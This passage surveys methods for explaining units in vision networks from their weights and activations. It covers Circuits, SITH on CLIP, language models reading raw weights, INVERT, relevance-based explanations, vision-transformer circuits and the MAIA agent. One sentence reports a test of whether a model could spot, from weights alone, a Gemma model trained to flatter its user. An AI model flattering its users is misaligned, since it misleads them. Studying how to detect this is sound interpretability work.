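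The weights between two units form a small grid, with one number per spatial offset, which can be interpreted once both units have names. Olah and colleagues show a 5 × 5 grid between two curve detectors. The later unit, in the early layer mixed3b, responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. The earlier one responds to simpler curves in the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later unit detects, so that unit assembles a long curve from pieces along it.

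The car detector from *Zoom In* works on the same principle with larger parts: windows, car bodies and wheels. To see what position and inhibition add, suppose that windows excite the unit from the upper half of the filter and inhibit it from the lower half, and that wheels do the reverse. With invented weights of 1 and −1, and part detectors that output 1 wherever their part appears, the sums are these:

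| Picture | Windows | Wheels | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | upper half | lower half | 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | lower half | upper half | −2 | 0 |
| Office front | both halves | none | 0 | 0 |

The exemplars of this unit would all be upright cars, which give us no reason to expect the unit to stay inactive when shown a wall of windows. We can predict this from the weights if the labels "window" and "wheel" are right.

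The filter can also be divided by position. At each position, it has one weight per input unit, and these weights together define a direction, which feature visualization can turn into an image. For the car detector, *Visualizing Weights* shows the resulting grid of images, with window-like patterns above wheel-like ones. The grid fits the whole filter into one readable figure. The method fails where a single position has large weights for several unrelated things, because one image then has to represent them all.

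### Multiplying weights through several layers

Sometimes the units directly upstream are hard to name and the ones before them are easier. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into few before an expensive convolution, and the units in them are often polysemantic. The Circuits authors skip over such layers by multiplying the weight matrices on either side. If $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ feeds a unit with incoming weights $w_2$, the unit's expanded weights are

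$$w_{\text{exp}} = w_2 W_1$$

The expression leaves out the ReLU. In practice, it is computed as a gradient after every non-linear step is replaced with the closest linear one. The grids for the curve detectors are already products of this kind.

The five strongest inputs to unit 208 of mixed3b all separate black-and-white regions from coloured ones. This suggests that the unit's response depends on colour, but not how. The expanded weights, obtained by multiplying back through one more layer, show that the inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre of the unit's window.

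Leaving out the ReLU can also erase the very thing that a unit does. Consider a unit that adds two upstream units with opposite preferences:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

The unit detects any difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, for example, it outputs 2. But the expanded weight from $x_1$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the one from $x_2$ is also zero, so the unit appears to have no inputs. *Visualizing Weights* describes a real case in mixed3b, a boundary detector. It receives input from units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, and from units that respond to the reverse. Units two layers back that respond to fine texture excite the boundary detector in some pictures and inhibit it in others, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. One remedy is to take the gradient on a particular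 image, which makes the explanation depend on real activations again.

In AlexNet, the approximation should be most reliable between conv3 and conv5, where only ReLUs separate the layers. Applying it from conv2 back to conv1 would also mean ignoring max-pooling and response normalization.

No one can inspect every weight, so Circuits mostly examines the largest ones and says that how much the rest matter is unknown. A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle from weights alone. Suppose that 20 of a conv5 unit's 1,728 incoming weights have size 0.1 and the other 1,708 have size 0.005. If every input equals 1, the large weights can contribute at most 2.0 and the small ones at most 8.5. If the small weights have random signs, they will mostly cancel and leave about 0.2. But if the small weights on inputs that are active together in real pictures mostly share a sign, they could outweigh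 the 20 large ones.

Instead of discarding the tail of small weights, one can look for patterns that the weights share. For example, the incoming weights of six texture-boundary units reduce largely to two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low, in different arrangements. But a factor is a mixture of units and can itself be polysemantic.

### How the authors checked their readings

The curve detectors received the closest scrutiny. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, and four of them use images: pictures optimized to excite the units, ImageNet exemplars, drawn curves and rotated exemplars. The other three use the weights. First, the incoming weights amount to a procedure for finding curves. Second, the units that use the detectors' output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Third, when the team set all the weights of a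 curve detector by hand, following the procedure they had inferred, the result behaved much like the trained detector.

Setting the weights by hand tests the explanation more strictly than telling a plausible story about the largest weights, because the copy would fail if a step were missing. The copy's success shows that the inferred procedure is enough to produce curve detection, but not that the trained unit does nothing else. Olah and colleagues say that many of the unit's smaller weights remain unexplained. They conclude, partly from the image tests, that any other cause of firing must be rare or weak.

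Weights also helped explain why some images excite a unit only moderately, which top exemplars do not. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, notes that edges and angles weakly activate curve-detecting units and treats this as a natural extension of the procedure that the weights implement. Presumably a straight edge matches the arc of positive weights for part of its length. Someone who had only the list of images might have thought that edges were a second meaning of the unit.

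All of this is done by hand. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and they wrote the descriptions themselves.

### Turning CLIP's weights into lists of phrases

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH, an automated method for describing part of CLIP's vision transformer in words from its weights, without running any images through it. SITH describes directions inside attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, rather than single neurons.

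If the rows of $X$ are the patch vectors, a head's output is

$$A\,X\,W_{VO}, \qquad W_{VO} = W_V W_O$$

The matrix $A$ holds the attention scores, which depend on the image and determine how much each patch receives from every other. $W_{VO}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, is fixed by training and determines what information moves. SITH ignores $A$ and splits $W_{VO}$ by singular value decomposition:

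$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head measures how far a patch vector points along $u_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $v_i$ to the residual stream. Each term resembles a transformer neuron with incoming weights $u_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, but it has no activation function, and the decomposition forces the directions to be at right angles to one another. There is no evident reason for the network's concepts to be stored at right angles. Gentile and colleagues analysed the last four layers of a large CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 terms per head, for a total of 4,096 output directions.

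CLIP multiplies its final image vector by a projection matrix to map it into the joint embedding space. SITH applies the same matrix to $v_i$, then compares the result with the text vectors of phrases from ConceptNet, a large dictionary of everyday concepts. (Vocabulary projection does something similar with a language model's tokens.) Taking only the closest phrase would lose information. If a direction represents red apples and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", the closest phrase captures only half of its meaning.

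Gentile and colleagues therefore build up a weighted sum of phrases, one at a time. In an invented two-dimensional example, "apple" is (1, 0), "red" is (0, 1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). "Apple" fits best and enters with weight 0.8. The remainder is (0, 0.6), so "red" comes next with weight 0.6, and the two together reproduce the direction. Left to itself, this procedure tends to pick phrases that reduce the remainder but have nothing to do with each other. The team's algorithm, COMP, adds a bonus for phrases that resemble those already in the set $S$:

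$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle \rho, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \langle \gamma, \gamma_j \rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the remainder, $\gamma$ the text vector of a candidate phrase, and $\lambda$ the size of the bonus. With five phrases per direction and $\lambda = 0.3$, the method described one direction in the last block as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". It described another, three blocks earlier, as "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A reader still has to infer that the second direction is about pairs.

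Even 50 phrases don't reproduce a direction exactly, but replacing the last block's directions with their five-to-fifty-phrase versions barely reduced classification accuracy, so the phrases seem to keep most of what the task uses. The team also found the pictures closest to each direction among 12 million captioned ones, and a language model consistently gave high scores to the match between these pictures and the phrases.

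The most convincing test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, many with backgrounds that don't suit the bird. A language model read the phrase lists and picked the directions related to backgrounds, and the team set the singular values of those directions to zero.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
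| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Here, phrases derived without any images predicted which parts of the model did harm. Other edits achieved less. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by at most 1.0 point. An attempt to suppress violent and sexual content barely raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe picture, from 29.3 to 29.5 percent. A model that other researchers had trained for this purpose reached 46.3 percent.

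The team tested the method on weight changes from fine-tuning, where they knew roughly what it should find. When the model was fine-tuned on flower pictures, the method named the leading directions of the change "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". When it was fine-tuned on pets, the method gave names of dog and cat breeds.

A neuron's outgoing vector lies in the same residual stream as these directions, so COMP could presumably describe it too, though Gentile and colleagues leave the MLP blocks to future work. The description would cover what the neuron adds to the stream, not what activates it. The method also wouldn't work on AlexNet, because its layers don't lead to a space shared with text. The closest equivalent in AlexNet is the last layer, where a unit's largest outgoing weights connect it to named classes.

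### Giving raw weights to a language model

A language model might be able to read the weights itself. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, a group at MIT published a post on 2 November 2026 claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work out what a network does from its weights. In the post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab printed the weights as rows of numbers and asked questions about them in ordinary language. Willison (2026) got one of the examples to work with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on his laptop.

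Takehi and colleagues did not test any image classifiers, and their reading questions were about whole networks or attention heads, not single neurons. According to the summary of their eight experiments in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra read policies for four simple video games, three diffusion models of 23,824 weights that draw circles, squares or triangles, and the middle blocks of three language models of 7.2 million weights. Other experiments used a car controller with 171,664 weights, a Go network, and two language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3.5-0.8B.

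Astra named all four games, all three shapes and, in all six attempts, the language the middle blocks had been trained on. It drew the shapes as outlines, though the diffusion models produce filled ones. In four attempts, it failed to tell from weights alone which of two Gemma models had been trained to flatter its user, but it succeeded when it could look at attention patterns on its own prompts. Most results rest on one to four attempts, and the post reports no controls for lucky guesses.

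The game network's first layer, like AlexNet's, acts on inputs whose meaning is known. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that the prompt told Astra what each input channel stood for, such as obstacles or moving objects, and that the first-layer weights mapped directly onto positions in the game.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair networks. They report that Astra traced Qwen's tendency to repeat itself to a direction in two layers, removed it, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent by altering only the output end of the model. The two edits changed different weights and both worked, so a successful repair doesn't establish that the explanation given with it is correct.

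In Kundu's reading experiments, which used newly trained networks, Claude named three of four Atari games and identified all ten untrained networks. It often gave default answers about training data, saying "English" in all 15 runs on character-level language models, whatever the language, and "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs on diffusion models of simple shapes.

Ahmed's study comes closest to AlexNet. He trained small convolutional classifiers with three convolutional layers and about 125,000 weights, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, without tools or class names. Claude was good at local arithmetic. For example, it noticed that the output weights of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, separate four classes from the other six. The four are vehicles and the six are animals. Claude reported that it read the first and last layers closely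 but only sampled the middle, and several of its claims about paths through the network failed when Ahmed checked them.

He then renumbered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network. Claude still found the group of four at its new position, but every class name it gave was wrong because it had taken the names from CIFAR-10's usual order. When he scrambled the weights within each array, accuracy fell to 7.78 percent, but Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 percent confidence. Claude also described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. One of that network's features fires most on trees, and Claude gave the label "frog" to the output that this feature favours.

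These were mostly single runs with a different model from Takehi's, and Ahmed says they don't refute the original post. But the frog error is the kind to expect when a model describes a hidden unit, because it can sum the unnamed inputs correctly and still give the unit a familiar but wrong name. Giving the model the class names would prevent this error in the last layer but not in the middle ones.

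Network size also matters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 tasks and concluded that the best models can read small networks but can't yet repair language models. This conclusion fits poorly with the Qwen result.

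Kundu measured 4.63 tokens per weight when weights are written to three decimals. At that rate, AlexNet's 60 million weights would take about 278 million tokens. The 1,728 incoming weights of one conv5 unit would take only about 8,000 tokens, which a current model can easily accept, but the prompt would also need a name for each of the 192 input channels that those weights multiply.

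## Putting images and weights into one explanation

Methods that describe units by their exemplars can name a unit's input channels, and the explainer can then use both images and weights. The steps below have published precedents, but no published study appears to have run the whole procedure on an image model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in a short overview of automatic explanations for vision neurons, describes methods that rely on activations, highly activating images, or pictures that the explainer generates and edits. CircuitLens adds circuit information to exemplars, but it works on language models.

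### A procedure built from published parts

Take a unit in conv4 of the original AlexNet.

1. Label each upstream unit in conv3 from its own exemplars, with a method such as MILAN.
2. Run the conv4 unit's exemplars through the network. At the position $p$ where the unit is most active, add up the products that belong to each upstream channel $c$:

$$C_c = \sum_d w_{c,d}\,x_c(p+d)$$

3. Rank the upstream units twice, once by these contributions and once by weight.
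4. List the downstream units in conv5 that have the largest weights on this unit's output, with their labels.
5. Give the explainer the exemplars, both rankings and the downstream list, and ask for one description.

Step 2 reduces the unit's 1,728 products to 192 numbers, one for each upstream channel. These numbers and the bias add up exactly to the value that enters the ReLU.

Here is an invented unit with three inputs and no bias. The first two number columns give its weights and the upstream activations on one of its exemplars. The last column gives the contributions on a second picture, where the upstream activations are the same except that the "round plain shape" unit is active at 1.5.

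| Upstream unit | Weight | Activation, exemplar | Contribution, exemplar | Contribution, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| wheel | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| round plain shape | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Sum | | | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| Activation after ReLU | | | 0.69 | 0 |

The wheel accounts for 87 percent of the response to the exemplar, although its weight is a third of the edge's. The unit does not respond to the second picture, although the wheel is still there. An explainer given only the exemplars would probably write "wheels". Given the weights too, it could write "wheels, but not next to a plain round shape such as a plate". If the strongest downstream unit were labelled "car", it could add that the unit's output supports a car detector.

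The procedure needs both rankings because a unit's inhibitors are mostly inactive in its exemplars. In the example, the round shape contributes nothing, so it would come last in a ranking by contribution.

Ranking by raw weight has a different problem, because the size of a weight depends on the scale of the upstream unit. For any positive $k$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying the edge unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 would leave the network's function unchanged. The edge would then have an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 0.09, which would move it from first place to last. A fairer ranking multiplies each weight by a high activation of the upstream unit, such as its 99th percentile over many images. If those levels were 0.2 for the edge, 2.0 for the wheel and 1.5 for the round shape, the products would be 0.18, 0.60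 and −0.75, and the inhibitory round shape would come first.

Images can also reveal inhibition if the explainer sees more than the usual exemplars. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses a language model to describe both the features that drive a neuron and those that go with minimal activation. For a ReLU unit, many images tie at zero, so they would have to be ranked by the sum before the ReLU. Even then, the second picture, at −0.06, would rank far above a picture of plates alone. Like exemplars, the lowest-ranked images also don't establish which feature is responsible. Plates might inhibit the unit because they are round, white or shiny, whereas the weight directly identifies the upstream unit responsible.

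In the same study, a model describes the images in text before a separate step looks for the common pattern. The rationale is that language models compare many texts better than vision-language models compare many images. This would suit the combined procedure, where half of the evidence is already text. The prompt also specifies concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a highlight" rather than "an eye". Such labels for upstream units would probably be more useful than object names, because a conv4 unit that combines a dark sphere with a pale surround may have nothing to do with eyes.

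### When the upstream labels are wrong

Suppose 70 percent of upstream labels are right, close to the rate at which crowd workers accepted Network Dissection's labels in conv5. If errors are independent, a description that relies on three of these labels has all three right about 34 percent of the time.

Exemplars can expose some wrong labels. If MILAN had called the wheel unit "clock faces", the cars in the exemplars would give the explainer grounds to discount that label. They can't expose a wrong label for the inhibitor, because it is inactive in all of them. A wrong label therefore does the most harm to the part of the explanation that only the weights can provide. One remedy would be to search the recorded activations for images in which the wheel unit is strongly active and the conv4 unit is inactive, then show the explainer the regions where the supposed inhibitor is active. The same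 method helps with polysemantic upstream units, since a unit that responds to both wheels and clocks can be labeled by what excites it in the conv4 unit's exemplars.

A real case of a wrong upstream label comes from Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, labels a unit with the concept that its activations separate best from everything else. For a unit $f$ and a concept, it computes

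$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x^-) < f(x^+)\big)$$

where $x^+$ is a random image that shows the concept and $x^-$ a random image that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The images need labels but no outlines, and the concepts can include combinations with "and", "or" and "not". Bykov and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories.

Using its original list of concepts, INVERT labelled unit 154 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 pictures with artificial watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit had not changed. INVERT chose the first label because the original list contained nothing better.

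Every unit in this layer connects directly to the class outputs, and Bykov and colleagues selected the three with the largest weights to the class "carton". These include unit 296, which detects boxes, and unit 154. An explanation of the class based on the first labels would have paired boxes with chameleons. The corrected label for unit 154 reveals that the network treats Chinese watermarks as evidence of a carton. On one photograph of a carton, a heatmap for unit 296 covers the box and one for unit 154 covers only the watermark.

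Bykov and colleagues drew similar diagrams for the class outputs "safe", with three units, and "monitor", with four. They labelled the units using data and chose them using the weights. Because they ranked the units by raw weight, the order depends on how active each unit tends to be. No explainer turns the labelled diagrams into sentences, and the meanings of the class outputs were known from the start.

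INVERT also shows that an upstream unit can be labelled in more than one way. For unit 88 in the same layer, the best three-term formula is "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When the formula has to cover a larger share of the images, it becomes "recreational vehicle or truck, and not pickup", with an AUC of 0.92. Either label could be used to explain a later unit, but the first would make that unit look more specialised.

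To test labels, Bykov and colleagues built classifiers by hand. They chose 46 classes from another dataset, Caltech101, and connected each to the single hidden unit that best matched the corresponding ImageNet concept, without using any Caltech pictures. This gave 44 percent accuracy on AlexNet and 47 percent on a large vision transformer, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. Combining the ten best units for each class, by taking the minimum of their rescaled activations, raised the transformer's accuracy to 79 percent but lowered AlexNet's to 31 percent. AlexNet's best-matching units therefore carry information about their labels, but the next-best ones seem to add more noise than evidence when combined this way.

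### Relevance scores and MILAN labels

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, do have a language model write the explanation, and they choose units by something close to contributions. Their pipeline explains why a ResNet18 assigned one image to one class. It relies on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the predicted class and passes a score backwards through the network. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance $R$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

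$$R_c = \frac{C_c}{\sum_{c'} C_{c'}}\,R$$

In the wheel example, a unit with relevance 1 would pass 0.87 to the wheel, 0.13 to the edge and nothing to the inactive inhibitor. Like contributions, these relevance scores combine weights with activations on one image.

The pipeline keeps the ten units with the highest scores. MILAN describes each unit in a phrase, and the unit's activation map, divided into a 3 × 3 grid, gives a rough position. GPT-4 turns these phrases and positions into a paragraph. For a photograph of a wall clock, the paragraph mentions "clocks and other gauges", round objects, rounded edges and an hourglass-shaped indent.

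To test whether the explanations reflect what the network does, Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to read one and pick up to five influential units from a list of MILAN descriptions. Switching off the chosen units changed the predicted class in 66 percent of cases, compared with 20 and 19 percent when people read the output of two baselines, an image captioner and a question-answering model. The set-up favours the pipeline because only its explanations use phrases from the list. The result is good evidence that LRP finds units that matter, but weaker evidence that MILAN describes them correctly. Neither baseline refers to units, so the comparison also doesn't show whether relevance scores are better than taking the ten most active units.

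In a second test, people covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image. The prediction changed in 88 percent of cases, compared with 50 and 60 percent for the baselines. Annotators found that GPT-4 had invented content in 8 percent of the texts and omitted content in 44 percent, though the prompt had asked for a summary. Wojciechowski and colleagues state that MILAN's labels and LRP's choice of units limit how faithful the explanations can be.

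If the backward pass started from a hidden unit, the method would explain that unit on one image. It would still need many images to support a general description, and it would miss inhibitors that happen to be inactive.

### Following a neuron's output into text

In CLIP, the downstream half of the procedure can work without labelled downstream units. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) traces how what a neuron writes into the residual stream reaches the output through later attention heads. These second-order effects are distinct from the neuron's direct effect, which reaches the output along the residual stream without passing through those heads.

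The shape of the calculation follows from the architecture. A neuron with outgoing vector $v$ adds $a(p)\,v$ to the stream at patch $p$. A later head $h$ reads that patch with attention $A_h(p)$ and applies its matrix $W_{VO}^{h}$. With CLIP's projection matrix $P$ at the end, and leaving out the rescaling steps, the total effect on one image is

$$\phi = \sum_h \Big(\sum_p A_h(p)\,a(p)\Big)\; v\,W_{VO}^{h}\,P$$

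The part in brackets comes from data and the rest from weights. SITH, which describes CLIP's attention heads from their weights, drops the attention scores. Keeping them makes the calculation depend on images, but also makes it possible to measure how much each neuron contributes for a given image.

One direction captures most of the sum, even though the sum could point in a different direction for every image. It could vary because each head transforms $v$ differently and the bracketed numbers change. The study uses the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects across a set of images as the main direction. Phrases can describe this direction because it lies in the joint embedding space.

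The method works better for some neurons than for others. In a 12-layer CLIP model, ablating second-order effects significantly changed ImageNet classification only for neurons in the late MLP blocks, just before the attention layers with the strongest direct effects on the output. Each of these neurons had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. Those images could serve as a different kind of exemplar, ranked by the neuron's effect on the output. A patch can strongly activate a neuron without producing a second-order effect if no later attention head attends to it.

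A phrase found this way describes only the neuron's output, so a full explanation would also have to cover its inputs. Like SITH, the calculation doesn't apply to AlexNet.

### Circuits of features in vision transformers

The incoming side is hard to read in a transformer because every earlier block writes to the same stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) deals with this by changing the units of explanation. It trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connects features in neighbouring layers. The strength of the connection from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ on a given image is

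$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the quantity to explain, usually the score of a class, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. If $d$ were a plain weighted sum, $\partial d/\partial u$ would be the weight, and its product with $u$ would be a contribution as in AlexNet. In a transformer the gradient also passes through attention, so it varies with the image. Weights enter only through it.

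Subtracting $u'$ is also useful because it lets an explanation include inhibitors that are absent from the exemplar. If the median activation of the round shape in the wheel example were 0.4, the shape's absence would count as $-0.5 \times (0 - 0.4) = 0.2$ in favour of the unit's response, and the shape would appear in the explanation. This is presumably rare with sparse features, because most are inactive on most images and have a median of about zero.

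People wrote the labels for 200 features per layer in three vision transformers, about 6,600 in all, using displays that included the most active patches and the classes that activate the feature most. Among the three strongest features per layer for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, green-colour features dominate the early layers, round shapes appear in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

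The objective $m$ can also be the activation of a single feature, which comes closest to explaining one unit from its inputs. A feature in layer 3 that detects the upper half of curves receives its input from line detectors and a simpler curve detector, and the line detectors build on colour-contrast features. Olah and colleagues found the same progression from lines to curves when they read circuits by hand in InceptionV1. Unlike those hand-read circuits, the circuits here don't show how features are arranged in space, because the model averages each feature over all patches. A circuit could include windows and wheels but could not show that the windows have to be above the wheels.

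The circuits also helped reduce the networks' reliance on misleading features. For example, the "freight car" feature in one of the last layers draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, though graffiti doesn't make something a freight car. Ablating such misleading features in seven classes, found using one image per class, made the networks better at telling real members of the class from pictures with only the misleading cue. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 points. A method that analyses the whole training set of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

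The comparison between features and neurons is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain single neurons this way. Faithfulness here means the share of the class score that remains when the network keeps only the selected circuit, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
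| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In CLIP, a list of the most important neurons does little better than a random list, so a short list of upstream neurons would probably leave out most of the computation. But the "neurons" in this comparison seem to be coordinates of the residual stream, and the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks might do better. The figures also depend heavily on how one computes the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without a correction for the noise, faithfulness in the supervised ViT drops from 94.1 to 74.2 percent for features and from 61.4 to 26.3 percent for neurons.

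| Study | What it explains | From weights | From data | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bykov and colleagues | A class output of ResNet18 | Choice of upstream units | Labels | The dataset's labels, combined by rule |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | One prediction of ResNet18 | Part of the relevance scores | Activations, positions, exemplars | MILAN, then GPT-4 |
| *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* | The output of one CLIP neuron | Paths through later heads | Activations, attention, the main direction | Phrases matched in the joint space |
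| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | A class score or one SAE feature | Gradients, in part | Exemplars, activations, gradients | Human annotators |

### Whether the extra evidence improves a description

None of the four studies shows that an explainer writes better descriptions when it has weights as well as images. Showing this would require having the same explainer describe the same units with and without the weights, and no such test seems to exist for AlexNet or for a vision transformer.

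*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest controlled comparison, though it adds a different kind of cue to the images. It uses two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, to describe SAE features in their own vision encoders. In the ordinary condition, the model receives the five images that most strongly activate a feature. In the combined condition, it receives the same images and prompt while the experimenters steer the encoder by adding the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at every position. The decoder vector consists of learned weights that serve as the feature's outgoing weights, but the model does not receive them as numbers and is given no information about upstream units.

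An image generator makes pictures from the description being scored. The score is the AUROC, the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more strongly than a random ImageNet picture does.

| What the explainer receives | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| A blank image with steering | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with inactive regions masked | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| The same with steering | 0.788 | 0.823 |
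| Top images with an activation heatmap | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| The same with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering helped in every pairing, by 0.05 to 0.07, so a second source of evidence can improve on exemplars alone. It hardly changed how well the described regions overlapped with the active ones. For example, the overlap score went from 0.211 to 0.216 with masked images on Gemma 3. The method requires a network with a language model attached, so it can't be used on AlexNet.

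The heatmaps in this experiment had a drawback that the AUROC doesn't measure. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering alone and top images differed most in overlap score, and counted cases where a description of the background had turned into a description of an animal. On InternVL3, they found 19 such cases with masked images and 125 with heatmaps. The heatmap leaves the animal visible, and the explainer tends to name it.

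Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, with much less evidence, in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They had GPT-4o-mini describe features from up to five top samples, each an image with a question. In one version, they added heatmaps of where the most relevant attention heads attended. They report that the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2, where F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall when a model uses the description to sort new samples. They call these results early and give neither a table nor a sample size. The features also belong to the language half of a vision-language model, not to an image classifier.

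That comparison has a further problem. In the version with heatmaps, the model that checked the descriptions also saw heatmaps, so part of the gain may reflect an easier sorting task. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure in almost the same words, but the two teams overlap and the later paper adds no new measurement. It does explain the method for choosing the heads, which multiplies gradients by the change in activations when an average image replaces the real one. The weights thus help to decide which heatmaps the explainer sees, but the explainer gets no information about the connections themselves.

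A direct test of weights would need at least three conditions for each unit: exemplars alone, exemplars with the unit's real list of upstream labels and contributions, and exemplars with another unit's list. The third condition would show whether the explainer uses the connections or merely benefits from a longer prompt. The choice of scoring images matters just as much. If a description of a wheel unit correctly adds "but not next to a plain round shape", the addition won't improve its score on the unit's top images, where the inhibitor is inactive, and will barely improve it on random images, which seldom contain a wheel. Measuring the benefit requires images that contain both a wheel and a plain round shape.

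## Experiments that test what a unit responds to

Exemplars don't show which of two things a unit responds to if the two always appear together, and weights are only as informative as the labels of the upstream units. To resolve some of the remaining ambiguity, an experimenter can change one thing in the picture and check whether the activation changes as the description predicts.

Take the unit that Hernandez and colleagues use to introduce MILAN, which responds to grass near animals. Its exemplars fit "grass", "animals" and "grass near animals" equally well. Four pictures are enough to separate these descriptions (the activations are invented):

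| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| No animal | 0.1 | 0 |

Removing the animal from the grass lowers the activation by 2.9, and replacing the grass with sand lowers it by 2.8. The first result alone might suggest an animal detector and the second a grass detector, but together they show that the unit needs both the animal and the grass. The exemplars all come from the top left cell, and a photo collection may contain few examples of the others, but image generators and editors can produce them. Describe-and-Dissect generates images only once, to choose among its candidate phrases, while MAIA and LINE use the result of each test to choose the next one.

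### MAIA: a model that writes its own experiments

MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, which consists of GPT-4V (a model that accepts both images and text) and a library of Python functions. GPT-4V writes a short program that calls the functions, receives the results and writes the next program. One of the main functions finds the ImageNet pictures that activate a unit most strongly, another generates new pictures to test a specific hypothesis, and a third edits a picture to check whether the unit needs a particular feature. MAIA can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe pictures without being given the current hypotheses, which should make the descriptions less biased.

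In one experiment, MAIA generated a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child, to see whether a unit responds to bow ties regardless of the wearer. For such a unit, the whole loop could go as follows (the activations are again invented):

1. MAIA requests the unit's 15 exemplars. They show men in dinner jackets, with the region around the neck highlighted and activations of about 8. MAIA lists three hypotheses: bow ties, collars and formal dress.
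2. It generates a dog in a bow tie, a child in a bow tie, and a man in a dinner jacket with an open collar. The activations are 8.3, 7.9 and 0.7, so it drops "collars" and "formal dress".
3. It edits the picture of the child with the instruction to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. The activation falls from 7.9 to 0.5.
4. It writes a longer description and a short label, "bow ties".

MAIA decides when the evidence is sufficient. If a unit responds to several things, MAIA is instructed to list them joined by "or".

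### How MAIA's descriptions held up

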